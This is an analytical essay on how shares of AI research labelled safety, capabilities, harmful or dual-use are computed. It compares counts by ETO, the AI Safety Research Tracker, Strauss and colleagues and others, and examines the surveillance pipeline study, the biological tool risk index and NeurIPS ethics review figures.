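# Can AI research be sorted into benign, risky and dual-use shares?

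## What is a research portfolio's benign share, and how would one compute it?

Artificial intelligence research includes training chatbots, reading X-rays, forecasting rain, and testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. People who argue about AI policy often say that some fraction of this research is beneficial, some is risky, and some is "dual-use", meaning it can serve both good and bad ends. To judge whether these fractions are real measurements, we need to know how someone would compute them.

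A research portfolio is a set of projects or outputs judged together, such as those of a laboratory, a funder, a conference or a field. Its benign share is the fraction labeled "beneficial" or "harmless".

People want this number for practical reasons. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counts the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to see whether each company deserves its reputation for caring about safety. The makers of the AI Safety Research Tracker, a database of conference papers described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, wanted to show funders and researchers which kinds of work the field neglects. Anyone who proposes a moratorium on a defined kind of research also has to say what it would spare. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,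 propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous AI research while leaving today's safe applications in use. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hopes in its summary that the restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect on fields outside AI, a hope that rests partly on a guess about the share of research they would spare.

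The usual labels are "safety" and "capabilities". Safety research is intended by its authors to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less data or computing power. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a working document on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site, makes a similar rough distinction, using "alignment work" for the effort to keep AI systems safe, reliable and in line with human values.

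A paper can satisfy both definitions, because the first depends on what its authors intend and the second on what the work brings about. For example, a method for making a chatbot more reliable may also make it more capable. This side effect is known as a capability externality, and the textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* advises safety researchers to watch for it. Many other papers satisfy neither definition in the sense that worries people. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo points out that most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research, and because there is so much of it, he thinks some published comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading.

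### The formula and the four choices in it

The arithmetic is easy. Give every item i in the portfolio a weight w_i. Then for any class C:

share of C = (sum of w_i over the items in C) / (sum of w_i over all items)

If every item has a weight of 1, the share is a simple proportion, so 30 safety papers out of 200 make 15%. The difficulty lies in deciding beforehand which items to include, how to weight them, how to define the class, and which person or machine assigns the labels.

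For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke took his items from the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and from DeepMind's index of publications. On LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, one commenter noted that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, and listed fifteen examples. Omitting those posts makes Anthropic's safety share too low. Another commenter raised a worse problem, which is that the leading laboratories rarely publish work that improves their best models. Leaving that work out of the total makes every laboratory's safety share too high, and a more careful search of public documents can't correct the error.

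A laboratory's safety share depends on whether one counts papers, people or computing power. An invented laboratory publishes 20 papers in a year, 10 of them on safety. It employs 150 researchers, of whom 30 work on safety, and spends 98% of its computing power on training its next model, about which it publishes nothing. Its safety share is 50% by papers, 20% by people, and at most 2% by computing power. All three figures are correct, so the laboratory and its critics can each cite the one that suits them. Finke calls equal weighting the biggest fault of his analysis, because a post on a company's front page is very different from a paper in an index. He suggests weighting by the number of authors or some other measure of effort. Government statisticians weight by money. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, has a chapter on sorting public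 research budgets by purpose.

Whether a paper counts as AI safety research depends on the definition used. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, defines AI safety research as work on making deployed systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. Its list of included topics covers undesired bias, so a paper on removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system counts. In the Tracker, the same paper would not count because it would go under "ethics & fairness", a class separate from "AI safety". Both schemes are reasonable. ETO deliberately made its definition broad to cover many plausible views of the field, and it warns users that the definition may not match theirs.

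The definition also has to account for papers that fit no specific class. The Tracker has four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and "general capabilities". A paper on forecasting rain fits only in the last. "General capabilities" therefore includes whatever the classifier did not place elsewhere, and its size is poor evidence of how much research makes AI in general more powerful.

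Studies differ in how they label articles. ETO had staff mark articles as safety or not, then built a classifier to reproduce their labels. The Tracker uses a large language model to label each article from its title and abstract. Finke gave a language model the title alone, asked for the probabilities that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else, and rounded the safety probability to yes or no. Rounding can change the share. If a model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, rounding yields a safety share of zero, while averaging the probabilities yields 40%.

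No one can check the claim that "thirty per cent of AI research is safety research" until the four choices behind it are stated, because a critic could change any one of them and get a different figure without disputing any fact about any paper.

### Topic, purpose and effect

Even if everyone agreed on the population and the weights, the labels would still be confusing, because people use one percentage to describe the research's topic, its purpose (what its authors or funders want from it) and its effect (what it leads to).

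Statisticians faced the first half of this problem long before AI became a concern. The OECD gives the example of a project, funded entirely by a defence ministry, to develop fuel cells for military posts in remote places. The project's content is energy research, but its objective is defence. The OECD recommends that governments classify research by its primary objective and collect this information from funders, since researchers are the least likely to supply it. International reports give only the main objective of each project, so an aircraft programme with military and civilian aims appears as wholly military.

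A real AI paper shows how much the answers can differ. *Finding Missing Children* (Deb, Aggarwal and Jain, 2019) addresses a weakness of face recognition. A face matcher turns a photograph into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the two open systems the paper used, and treats two photographs with similar lists as showing the same person. A child's face changes so much with age that the lists are no longer similar. The researchers trained a small add-on with pairs of photographs of the same child at different ages. Given the numbers for a face at one age, it predicts the numbers at another. They tested it on the case of Carlina White, who was kidnapped from a New York hospital at 19 days old and found her parents 23 years later. They used her adult photograph to search for her baby photograph in a gallery of 12,873 faces. The matcher CosFace ranked the baby photograph 3,069th on its own and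 268th with the add-on.

The topic here is face recognition. It is not safety research under ETO's definition, which excludes the use of AI on problems that exist independently in other domains and gives crime prevention as an example. It would fall under "general capabilities" in the Tracker's scheme. Someone who sees face recognition mainly as a surveillance technology would classify it as "risky".

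Judged by its purpose, the paper is clearly benign. Its stated aim, which there is no reason to doubt, is to reunite abducted and trafficked children with their families, and it describes the result as a "contribution to the social good".

The effect is harder to state. The add-on works with any ordinary face matcher, whoever owns it and whatever they use it for. It also helps slightly with adults, raising accuracy from 99.50% to 99.58% on a standard test of matching adults across ages. That gain is too small to make the paper a surveillance breakthrough, but the paper also does not show that the method has found any living child. On the day of publication, an honest labeller judging by effect could say only that it depended on who used the method.

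Delhi's use of face recognition suggests why the purpose does not settle the matter, since a system acquired for the same purpose, sincerely or not, was put to quite different uses. *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* (Tripathi and Jain) recounts that the city's police first obtained the software to trace missing children, under a 2018 court direction. That same year they told the court that its accuracy was only 2%. In December 2019 they used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister (Chandran, 2019, *Privacy fears as Indian police use facial recognition at Modi rally*), and the next year they acknowledged using it for police investigations. By 2026 the network had grown to some 25,000 cameras, and police were using footage from its AI-enabled cameras to identify people they suspected of violence at a protest march, according to The News Minute's *Delhi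 Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny*. Deb and colleagues' paper did not cause any of this, since Delhi's police had their system before the paper came out.

So the paper is "capabilities" or "risky" by topic, "beneficial" by purpose and "dual-use" by effect. For the uses people usually have in mind, effect should count, because a funder wants its money to do good and a moratorium is supposed to prevent harm. But nobody can tell a paper's effect from its title and abstract. The Tracker's makers considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because language models judge it poorly and even human judgements can contradict each other.

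Ngo thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor forecasting. Important ideas tend to link fields in ways that become apparent only as the work proceeds, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, so two of them could agree on everything a paper will lead to and still give it opposite labels. Those who think the alignment problem is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Others defend work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their answers), which critics see as a boost to capabilities.

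One could classify research by its purpose rather than its effects. A commenter on Ngo's post proposed defining alignment research as research whose goals are primarily about making AI aligned. The commenter argued that people usually state their motives, and that researchers can judge their own motives far more easily than the long-run impact of their work. Ngo objects that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. It would count someone who trains a more powerful model in order to study its safety as an alignment researcher, but exclude someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity, even if the second person's findings turned out to be more useful. He also fears that grants would go to people who profess the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge the proposal and not the proposer's intentions, which is a substantial concession.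 Purpose may be a fair guide for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it is a weak basis for a statistic, particularly when the laboratory being measured states its own purpose.

### Why dual-use is not a third slice

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so a dual-use paper can also be beneficial in purpose or be safety research. This overlap is a problem for the familiar pie chart of beneficial, risky and dual-use research, because each item in a pie chart must fall in only one slice.

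Suppose a portfolio has 100 papers, of which 60 have a beneficial purpose, 80 contain something a malicious person could use, and 45 are in both groups. The portfolio is then 60% beneficial and 80% dual-use, which adds up to 140%. Putting each paper in only one category requires a rule for the 45 that fit both. The benign share is 60% if those papers are labeled beneficial and 15% if they are labeled dual-use.

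Survey evidence suggests that this overlap exists in practice. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, to rate how open their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation scored 3.8 and research on ethics scored 4.1. Respondents' worries included "ethics washing", the use of such work to make a product look respectable. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, which the Tracker counts as safety research, scored 3.0. Only 48 people completed the survey, and an area needed just three answers to appear in the results, so the ranking should not carry much weight. The more telling result is that no listed area scored below 2.7, which suggests that researchers across these areas saw some potential for misuse in their own work.

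The size of the dual-use class depends almost entirely on how "dual-use" is defined. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that AI has no standard definition and that other fields have conflicting ones. In export control, the term means goods with both civilian and military uses. Elsewhere it means a technology with a good primary use and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) treats these as two separate dilemmas with the same name. Software that can write fraudulent emails could be dual-use in the second sense even if it has no military use.

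On the broader reading, almost all AI research is dual-use. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, call AI inherently dual-use and hold that many, if not most, of its peaceful applications can be used for harm. That seems right, but it puts the dual-use share near 100% for any portfolio, so the share doesn't help distinguish one laboratory or project from another.

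Narrower definitions avoid this by adding conditions. American policy on the life sciences singles out "dual use research of concern", which the archived government page *Dual-Use Research* defines as work that one can reasonably expect to yield something people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Each condition excludes some papers and requires a judgement about effects. Kaffee and colleagues instead narrow the term by intent, defining dual use as the malicious reuse of something its makers created without harmful intent. They exclude unintended harms, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, and work whose main use is already harmful, for which their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A count based on their definition would leave both kinds of harm outside the dual-use class, and readers could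 easily mistake them for part of the benign share unless the count had another class for them.

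## How much AI research is about safety?

Published counts of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to about 12%. The low figure comes from the largest count, which covers every kind of AI research published in English. The high figure comes from a count of papers that eleven leading companies and universities published on language models and similar systems. Both figures can be right because the counts cover different things.

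### The main counts

The broadest count comes from ETO, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI articles.

Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, according to ETO's *Documentation* of its database. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which looked for particular words, venues or dates, and used the rules' outputs to train a classifier. Finally, they ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in the database. It misses some safety articles and wrongly includes some that aren't about safety.

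Besides work on bias, ETO counts research on explainability and robustness as safety research. Robustness means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar, corrupted or hostile. A paper on helping a factory camera cope with a dirty lens would count, but one proposing an international treaty on AI probably would not, because ETO tends to leave out public policy. It also leaves out most work on privacy in machine learning, and work that only makes AI systems more accurate or efficient.

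ETO has since moved its data forward by a year, to 2019–2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. About 3% of AI articles in the new data are about safety, a share that has to be worked out from the country tables. The AI safety table lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation, which is 21% of the total, so there are about 56,000 safety articles. The table for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organisation, which is 25% of the total, so there are about 1.85 million AI articles.

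I would be rash to read this as a rise of half in a single year.

ETO improved its underlying database between the two releases, and the American share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21%. That implies the number of American safety articles fell even though the world total grew. Research does not usually change that fast, so the database changes may explain part of this drop and some of the apparent rise in the safety share.

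The AI Safety Research Tracker covers far fewer papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 55,794, which are all the papers accepted since 2019 by the three big machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The Tracker's language model classed 2,328 of these (4.2%) as AI safety. The share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, but the 2026 count includes only ICLR and ICML.

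The Tracker describes this as roughly a 25-fold increase. The growth is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the 2019 count was only nine papers. If the model had found five more that year, the increase would have been 16-fold. The current level is more reliable because it is based on 999 safety papers out of 11,979.

Nearly three quarters of the Tracker's safety papers fall into four areas: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some topics that safety organisations care about hardly appear. For example, only nine papers are about control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. The Tracker does not count workshops, preprints or blog posts, where its makers warn that much safety work appears.

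Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found the highest share, 12.5%, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies or six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as "safety and reliability" research, a category that includes policy research and work on making products more dependable once people are using them.

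In their figures, safety papers make up 15% of companies' generative AI papers (383 of 2,540) and 12% of universities'. The 2,540 combines the 383 safety papers with the 2,157 papers listed under "all generative AI". Despite its name, that category must leave out the safety papers, because the totals add up to 9,439 only if it does. A reader could easily divide 383 by 2,157 instead and get 18%, which is too high.

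| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | English-language AI articles | Broad, including bias and explainability | about 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | About 1.85 million English-language AI articles | The same | about 3%, derived from country figures |
| The Tracker, 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers at three conferences | Narrower, with fairness and truthfulness in other classes | 4.2% |
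| The Tracker, 2026 only | 11,979 papers at two conferences | The same | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–2025 | 9,439 generative AI papers from eleven institutions | Broad, including reliability and policy | 12.5% |

### Why the company count cannot rank the companies

For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and plotted the safety share of each company's research over time. The share rises for OpenAI, rises slightly for DeepMind and falls for Anthropic. He concludes that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

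The data can't support that ranking. Companies choose blog posts based on what they want the public to notice, and Finke thinks OpenAI is choosier than Anthropic. DeepMind's index is less selective than either blog. The sources also cover different periods, with the OpenAI posts going back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind index only to 2023.

DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, as a commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 40 of its 233 papers were about safety and 100 were about biology, weather and other sciences. Closing the science division would then raise DeepMind's safety share from 17% to 30% without adding any safety research.

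Even the trends within each company are hard to interpret. Finke acknowledges that Anthropic's safety share may have fallen only because the people who build its products began to publish more, and that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. He aptly describes the exercise as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know.

### Why the figures differ

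Much of the gap between ETO's 3% and the Tracker's 4.2% comes from the years they cover. 43% of the Tracker's papers date from 2025 and 2026, when the safety share was highest. For 2019 to 2024, the years in ETO's latest data, the Tracker has 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share.

Different definitions of safety probably account for much of the remaining difference. ETO counts fairness and all kinds of explainability as safety, while the Tracker puts fairness and much of the work on explaining AI decisions in other classes. The growth rates fit this explanation. ETO's safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, whereas the Tracker's went from 9 to 101 between 2019 and 2023. A broad definition includes fields that were already large, so its count grows more slowly in percentage terms. Confirming the explanation would require applying ETO's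 definition to the Tracker's papers.

Counts based on narrower definitions are much smaller, though the definition is only part of the reason. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues, who used a wider definition, found 383 company papers, nearly five times as many. But they also covered two more companies and nearly three more years, and they accepted papers with any author from a company. Delaney and colleagues required the first author to work there, unless the company had put the paper on its own website.

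Another way to count safety papers is to follow citations instead of writing a definition. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers and gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, then picked out those it confidently classified as safety papers. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, against roughly 56,000 in ETO's count. A robotics paper on coping with faulty sensors could be in ETO's total, but it would not enter this database unless it cited at least three of the starting papers. The author acknowledges that the result depends on the starting papers.

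Even under a single definition of safety research, the share depends on whose articles are counted. In ETO's latest data, about 4.5% of AI articles with an author at an American organisation are about safety, compared with about 1.5% of those with an author at a Chinese one and 7% of Microsoft's. The world share therefore depends partly on how much each country publishes. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac, the data omit articles published only in Chinese. If those articles resemble the English-language ones from China, including them would lower the world share. None of these counts include unpublished research.

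Strauss and colleagues' figure is high largely because of which papers they counted. They searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", which excludes most research on robots, medical images and mathematical theory. Current safety research concentrates on language models, so the search excludes a much larger share of other papers than of safety papers. They also added all the research posts on the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a lot about safety.

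The answer also depends on whether one counts papers, fractions of papers or people. When Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only with its fraction of a paper's authors, their sample shrank by about two fifths. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts people instead, and estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at one of five giant AI companies, and less than 3%, 3%, 2% and 1% at the others. Those percentages are of all staff, so hiring more salespeople would lower a company's figure even if its safety team stayed the same size.

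### The denominator is a choice too

All of these shares need a total for AI research, and researchers disagree about that total almost as much as they do about safety. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tried four ways of finding AI papers in CSET's collection of some 72 million publications since 2010:

- Searching titles and abstracts for a list of keywords found 2.5 million papers.
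- Comparing each paper's text with descriptions of academic fields found 2.7 million.
- A classifier trained on the subject labels in arXiv, a large repository of preprints, also found 2.7 million.
- Grouping papers that cite one another, and accepting a whole group if most of it looked like AI, found 1.7 million.

The two methods that found 2.7 million papers overlapped only partly, as the classifier found just 56% of the papers identified from the field descriptions. About five million papers counted as AI under at least one of the four methods, but only about 595,000 did under all four.

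If all four methods counted the same 50,000 safety papers as AI research, those papers would make up 8.4% of the papers on which all four methods agree, 2.9% of those in the citation groups, 1.8% of those the classifier found and 1% of those found by at least one method. In practice, the number of safety papers would also vary, because a method leaves out any it doesn't recognise as AI, but it wouldn't necessarily vary in proportion to the total.

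Schoeberl and colleagues also tested the methods on 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences, nearly all of which ought to count as AI. The field descriptions identified 44% of them as AI, the keywords 50%, the citation groups 76% and the classifier 81%. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for work in English, and ETO uses a classifier of this kind for its own AI total. The classifier seems the best of the four methods, although the test overstates its performance because many of the conference papers were also in its training data.

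The Tracker avoids this problem by counting everything that three conferences accepted. Its total is exact and anyone can check it. But its share describes only those conferences, and most AI research appears elsewhere.

### Where safety stops and ethics begins

Counting research on fairness and social harm as safety research can double the safety share. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442.

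They then gave each paper a score:

score = safety keywords matched / (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure safety", one with a score of 0 is "pure ethics", and everything in between is "mixed". There were 2,874 safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed papers (9.5%). As a share of all 102,329 papers, safety is 2.8% on its own, 3.4% with the mixed papers and 6.3% with ethics as well. The last figure is somewhat too high for AI research in general, because three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or security.

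The scoring rule also makes the two fields look less separate when more text is scored. An abstract with one safety keyword and no ethics keywords counts as pure safety, but a single ethics keyword in a longer version would make it mixed. The same thing happens when Roytburg and Miller score people by combining their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, compared with 9.5% of papers. An author can be mixed without writing any mixed papers, for example by writing one paper on deceptive AI and another on racial bias.

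In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted papers by source instead of by keyword. Their ethics collection is everything from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, except talk and workshop proposals. No conference with full peer review is devoted solely to AI safety, so they built the safety collection from an earlier review and the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. This gave them 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

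The size of each collection depends on which sources were searched, so the collections don't show that the two fields are the same size. Searching ten more laboratories would have added safety papers, and including a law journal would have added ethics papers. Sorting by origin also separates similar work. A paper on explaining a model's decisions could count as ethics if it appeared at FAccT and as safety if it came from a laboratory on the list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two groups share many concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

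### What is left over

The safety share of AI research does not show how much of the rest is dangerous, though people are often tempted to treat all of the rest that way. With the Tracker's 2026 figure, that would make nearly 92% of machine-learning research risky. The Tracker's makers do not say this, but their label for the largest remaining class, "general capabilities", encourages that reading.

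However, that class contains every paper that fits none of the other three. It includes a method for training larger language models, but also the paper on forecasting rain, a model of protein folding, a system for spotting tumours and a lot of mathematics.

Two conference papers that Schoeberl and colleagues mention show how broad the "general capabilities" class can be. One, from ICML in 2017, gives guarantees for "greedy" algorithms, which build a solution by taking the option that looks best at each step. The other, from NeurIPS in 2018, is about solving optimisation problems across a network of computers. Both are too old for the Tracker, but a similar paper today would have to be classed as "general capabilities". The classifier that Schoeberl and colleagues prefer did not recognise either paper as AI research.

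The size of a residual class like "general capabilities" depends on how many other classes there are. If the Tracker added classes for medicine and pure theory, "general capabilities" would shrink, but the research would be no safer. The class also does not set an upper limit on risky research, since a paper in the safety class may also make AI more capable. Measuring risky work requires describing what makes work risky and searching for papers that fit the description.

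The safety share isn't a good measure of benign research either. A hospital laboratory that used AI only to read X-rays would have a safety share of zero. ETO's Almanac lists nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine for 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research and more than three times the number it lists on safety. This count is broad, since an article qualifies if medicine is among its three best-matching subjects, and some medical AI does harm. Still, most people who want to know how much AI research is beneficial would count much of this work.

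Adding the medical share to the safety share could also count some papers twice, because ETO's categories can overlap. A paper on explaining an AI system's cancer diagnoses, for example, could belong to both. Some safety papers would also be hard to classify as benign. The Tracker's safety total includes 286 papers on red-teaming, a field in which researchers often publish working methods for getting a model to misbehave.

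## How much AI research has been counted as harmful or dual-use?

Few people have tried to count harmful AI research directly, and their results vary much more than the safety counts. Reviewers at NeurIPS raise ethical concerns about roughly 3% to 5.5% of the papers submitted each year. Biosecurity specialists rated 23% of a set of leading biological AI tools as a high concern. A study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, found that 90% of sampled papers extracted data about people.

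### Surveillance in computer vision

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues asked how much computer-vision research ends up in surveillance technology. They collected the papers published between 1990 and 2020 by CVPR, the field's leading conference, and used an existing database to find patents that cite them. This gave them more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents.

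They read a sample of it by hand, consisting of 100 papers and 100 patents. For each year from 2010, they drew random pairs of a paper and a patent that cites it. Six people, some of them computer-vision specialists and some outsiders, noted the most specific kind of human data in each document. Among the papers, 35% dealt with parts of the body, most often faces, 36% with whole bodies, 18% with "human spaces" such as homes, offices and streets, and 1% with other traces of people's lives, such as their preferences or location. In total, 90% of the papers dealt with human data in one of these forms, compared with 86% of the patents. Another 9% of the papers referred only to "images", "objects" or the like, and 1% dealt solely with non-human data.

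A computer search classified the full collection, using a list of words that suggest a technology targets people. The readers drew up the list and checked each word by reading ten random patents that contained it. They dropped words with other common meanings, such as "store", which in a patent usually refers to computer memory. A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained any of the remaining words, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if any such patent cited it. Of the papers cited by any patent, 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s counted as used in surveillance.

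The rule gives papers a higher share than patents because a paper counts if even one of the patents citing it is a surveillance patent. Only about half of the patents, some 11,000 of 23,000, were surveillance patents. If those were spread at random, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of counting, a paper with two 75%, and a paper with three nearly 88%. A subfield whose papers are cited by more patents would therefore look more devoted to surveillance, even if those patents were no more likely to be surveillance patents. A patent may also cite a paper only as background, so a citation does not prove that the technology builds on that paper.

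Neither share describes computer vision as a whole, because both leave out papers that no patent cites. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers, patents cite 400 of them, and 360 of those 400 deal with human data. That is 90% of the cited papers, but the share for the whole conference could be between 36% and 96%, depending on how many of the 600 unexamined papers also deal with human data. The news site Scimex missed this distinction in the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which claims that most computer-vision research is for spying on people.

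Calling this research "spying" is a further leap, since analysing images of people is not the same as surveillance. A car that brakes for pedestrians and the face-matching add-on for finding missing children both extract data about people. The "human spaces" class is even broader. One of the team's examples is a paper on dividing a scene into its objects, illustrated with a picture taken inside an office.

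Kalluri and colleagues anticipate this objection. They take their definition of surveillance from the academic field that studies it: gathering, or even attending to, data that can be connected to other people. On this view, surveillance can be harmful even if nobody intends harm, because the possibility of being watched can make people fearful and cause them to censor themselves. The team also points out that the papers and patents themselves describe the uses it counted, so researchers cannot dismiss those uses as unforeseeable misuse by others.

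They add that the wording of papers hides some of the human data. One paper in the sample is presented as improving object classification and never mentions humans, but tiny print in its first figure shows that its "objects" include "person" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of the team, argued in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. For these reasons, the team thinks its figures may be too low.

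The point about wording is convincing, and it casts doubt on any count that labels papers from their titles and abstracts. The definition is reasonable for studying surveillance, but it doesn't work for harmful research because it puts the pedestrian detector in the same class as a system for tracking protesters. A regulator would want to keep the first while restricting the second. Abeba Birhane, another member of the team, told Trinity College Dublin that the findings contradict the general belief that only a small portion of computer-vision research is harmful. But the findings show only that research on analysing people is very common among papers that lead to patents. How much of it is harmful depends on who uses the technology and on whom, which the count did not measure.

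### Biological tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to measuring danger. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the index to assess programs that help biologists with jobs such as designing proteins or developing vaccines. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the assessors rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. They recommended no immediate action for the other 29, about half.

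For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), assessors defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools across them, from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that describes the same assessment, gives 1,107. From the tools they found, the assessors picked 57 at the frontier of the field. They scored each on the capabilities that would matter for misuse, its maturity and its availability, then combined the scores into a single rating.

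The 13 Red tools are 23% of the finalists and 1.1% of all the tools found. Nobody rated the other thousand or so, so the Red share of biological AI tools is unknown. Among the tools found, it is at least 1.1%. It would be 23% if the unrated tools were Red at the same rate as the finalists, which is unlikely because the assessors chose the finalists for being advanced. The true share is probably between the two, but that is a guess, since an older tool may be easier to obtain and more thoroughly tested than a new one.

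Extending the result to biological AI research in general would be a bigger mistake, because the index covers tools and plenty of research never produces one. An epidemiologist who uses machine learning to find out why a hospital's infection rate rose may publish a paper and no software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief that many biological AI tools are defensive or analytic, such as those for quality control, and the brief mostly doesn't cover them.

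A Red rating also depends on how accessible a tool is, not only on the research behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the high ratings to dangerous capabilities and accessibility together, and says that 61.5% of the tools concerned, which works out at eight of the 13, were fully open source. If the developers of one of those eight stopped offering it for download, its availability score could fall even though the published research had not changed. Developers do not seem to hold back the more worrying tools, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility.

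Outsiders cannot check the ratings, because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend-style research competition, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) think the names were deliberately withheld to avoid giving malicious people a list of tools to seek out. That is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many ratings were close calls. With so few tools, moving one from Red to Amber would lower the Red share by almost two percentage points.

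The ratings will also go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the finalists were released in the 18 months before the research, and RAND is now building an observatory to find and rate new tools continuously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The other 97% are not necessarily dangerous, since a program that only counts cells in a microscope image, for example, has little potential for misuse.

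### Ethics reviews at conferences

Conferences have instead asked authors to identify possible harms in their own work, something researchers had seldom done unprompted. Kalluri and colleagues, citing *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a 2022 study by Birhane and others, note that AI research rarely discusses its potential negative consequences. A count based on authors' own warnings would have classed hardly any research as harmful, whatever the papers contained.

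In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society in a "broader impact" section. This made authors think about harm, but it could not show what share of papers were harmful, because every paper had to discuss negative consequences. Authors also had an obvious reason to describe their own work favorably. The conference replaced the sections with a checklist the next year.

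The ethics reviews that NeurIPS introduced at the same time do produce a number. Technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and specialist ethics reviewers then examine it. The figures for 2021 come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the later ones come from the conference's reports (NeurIPS, 2023; NeurIPS, 2024).

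| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

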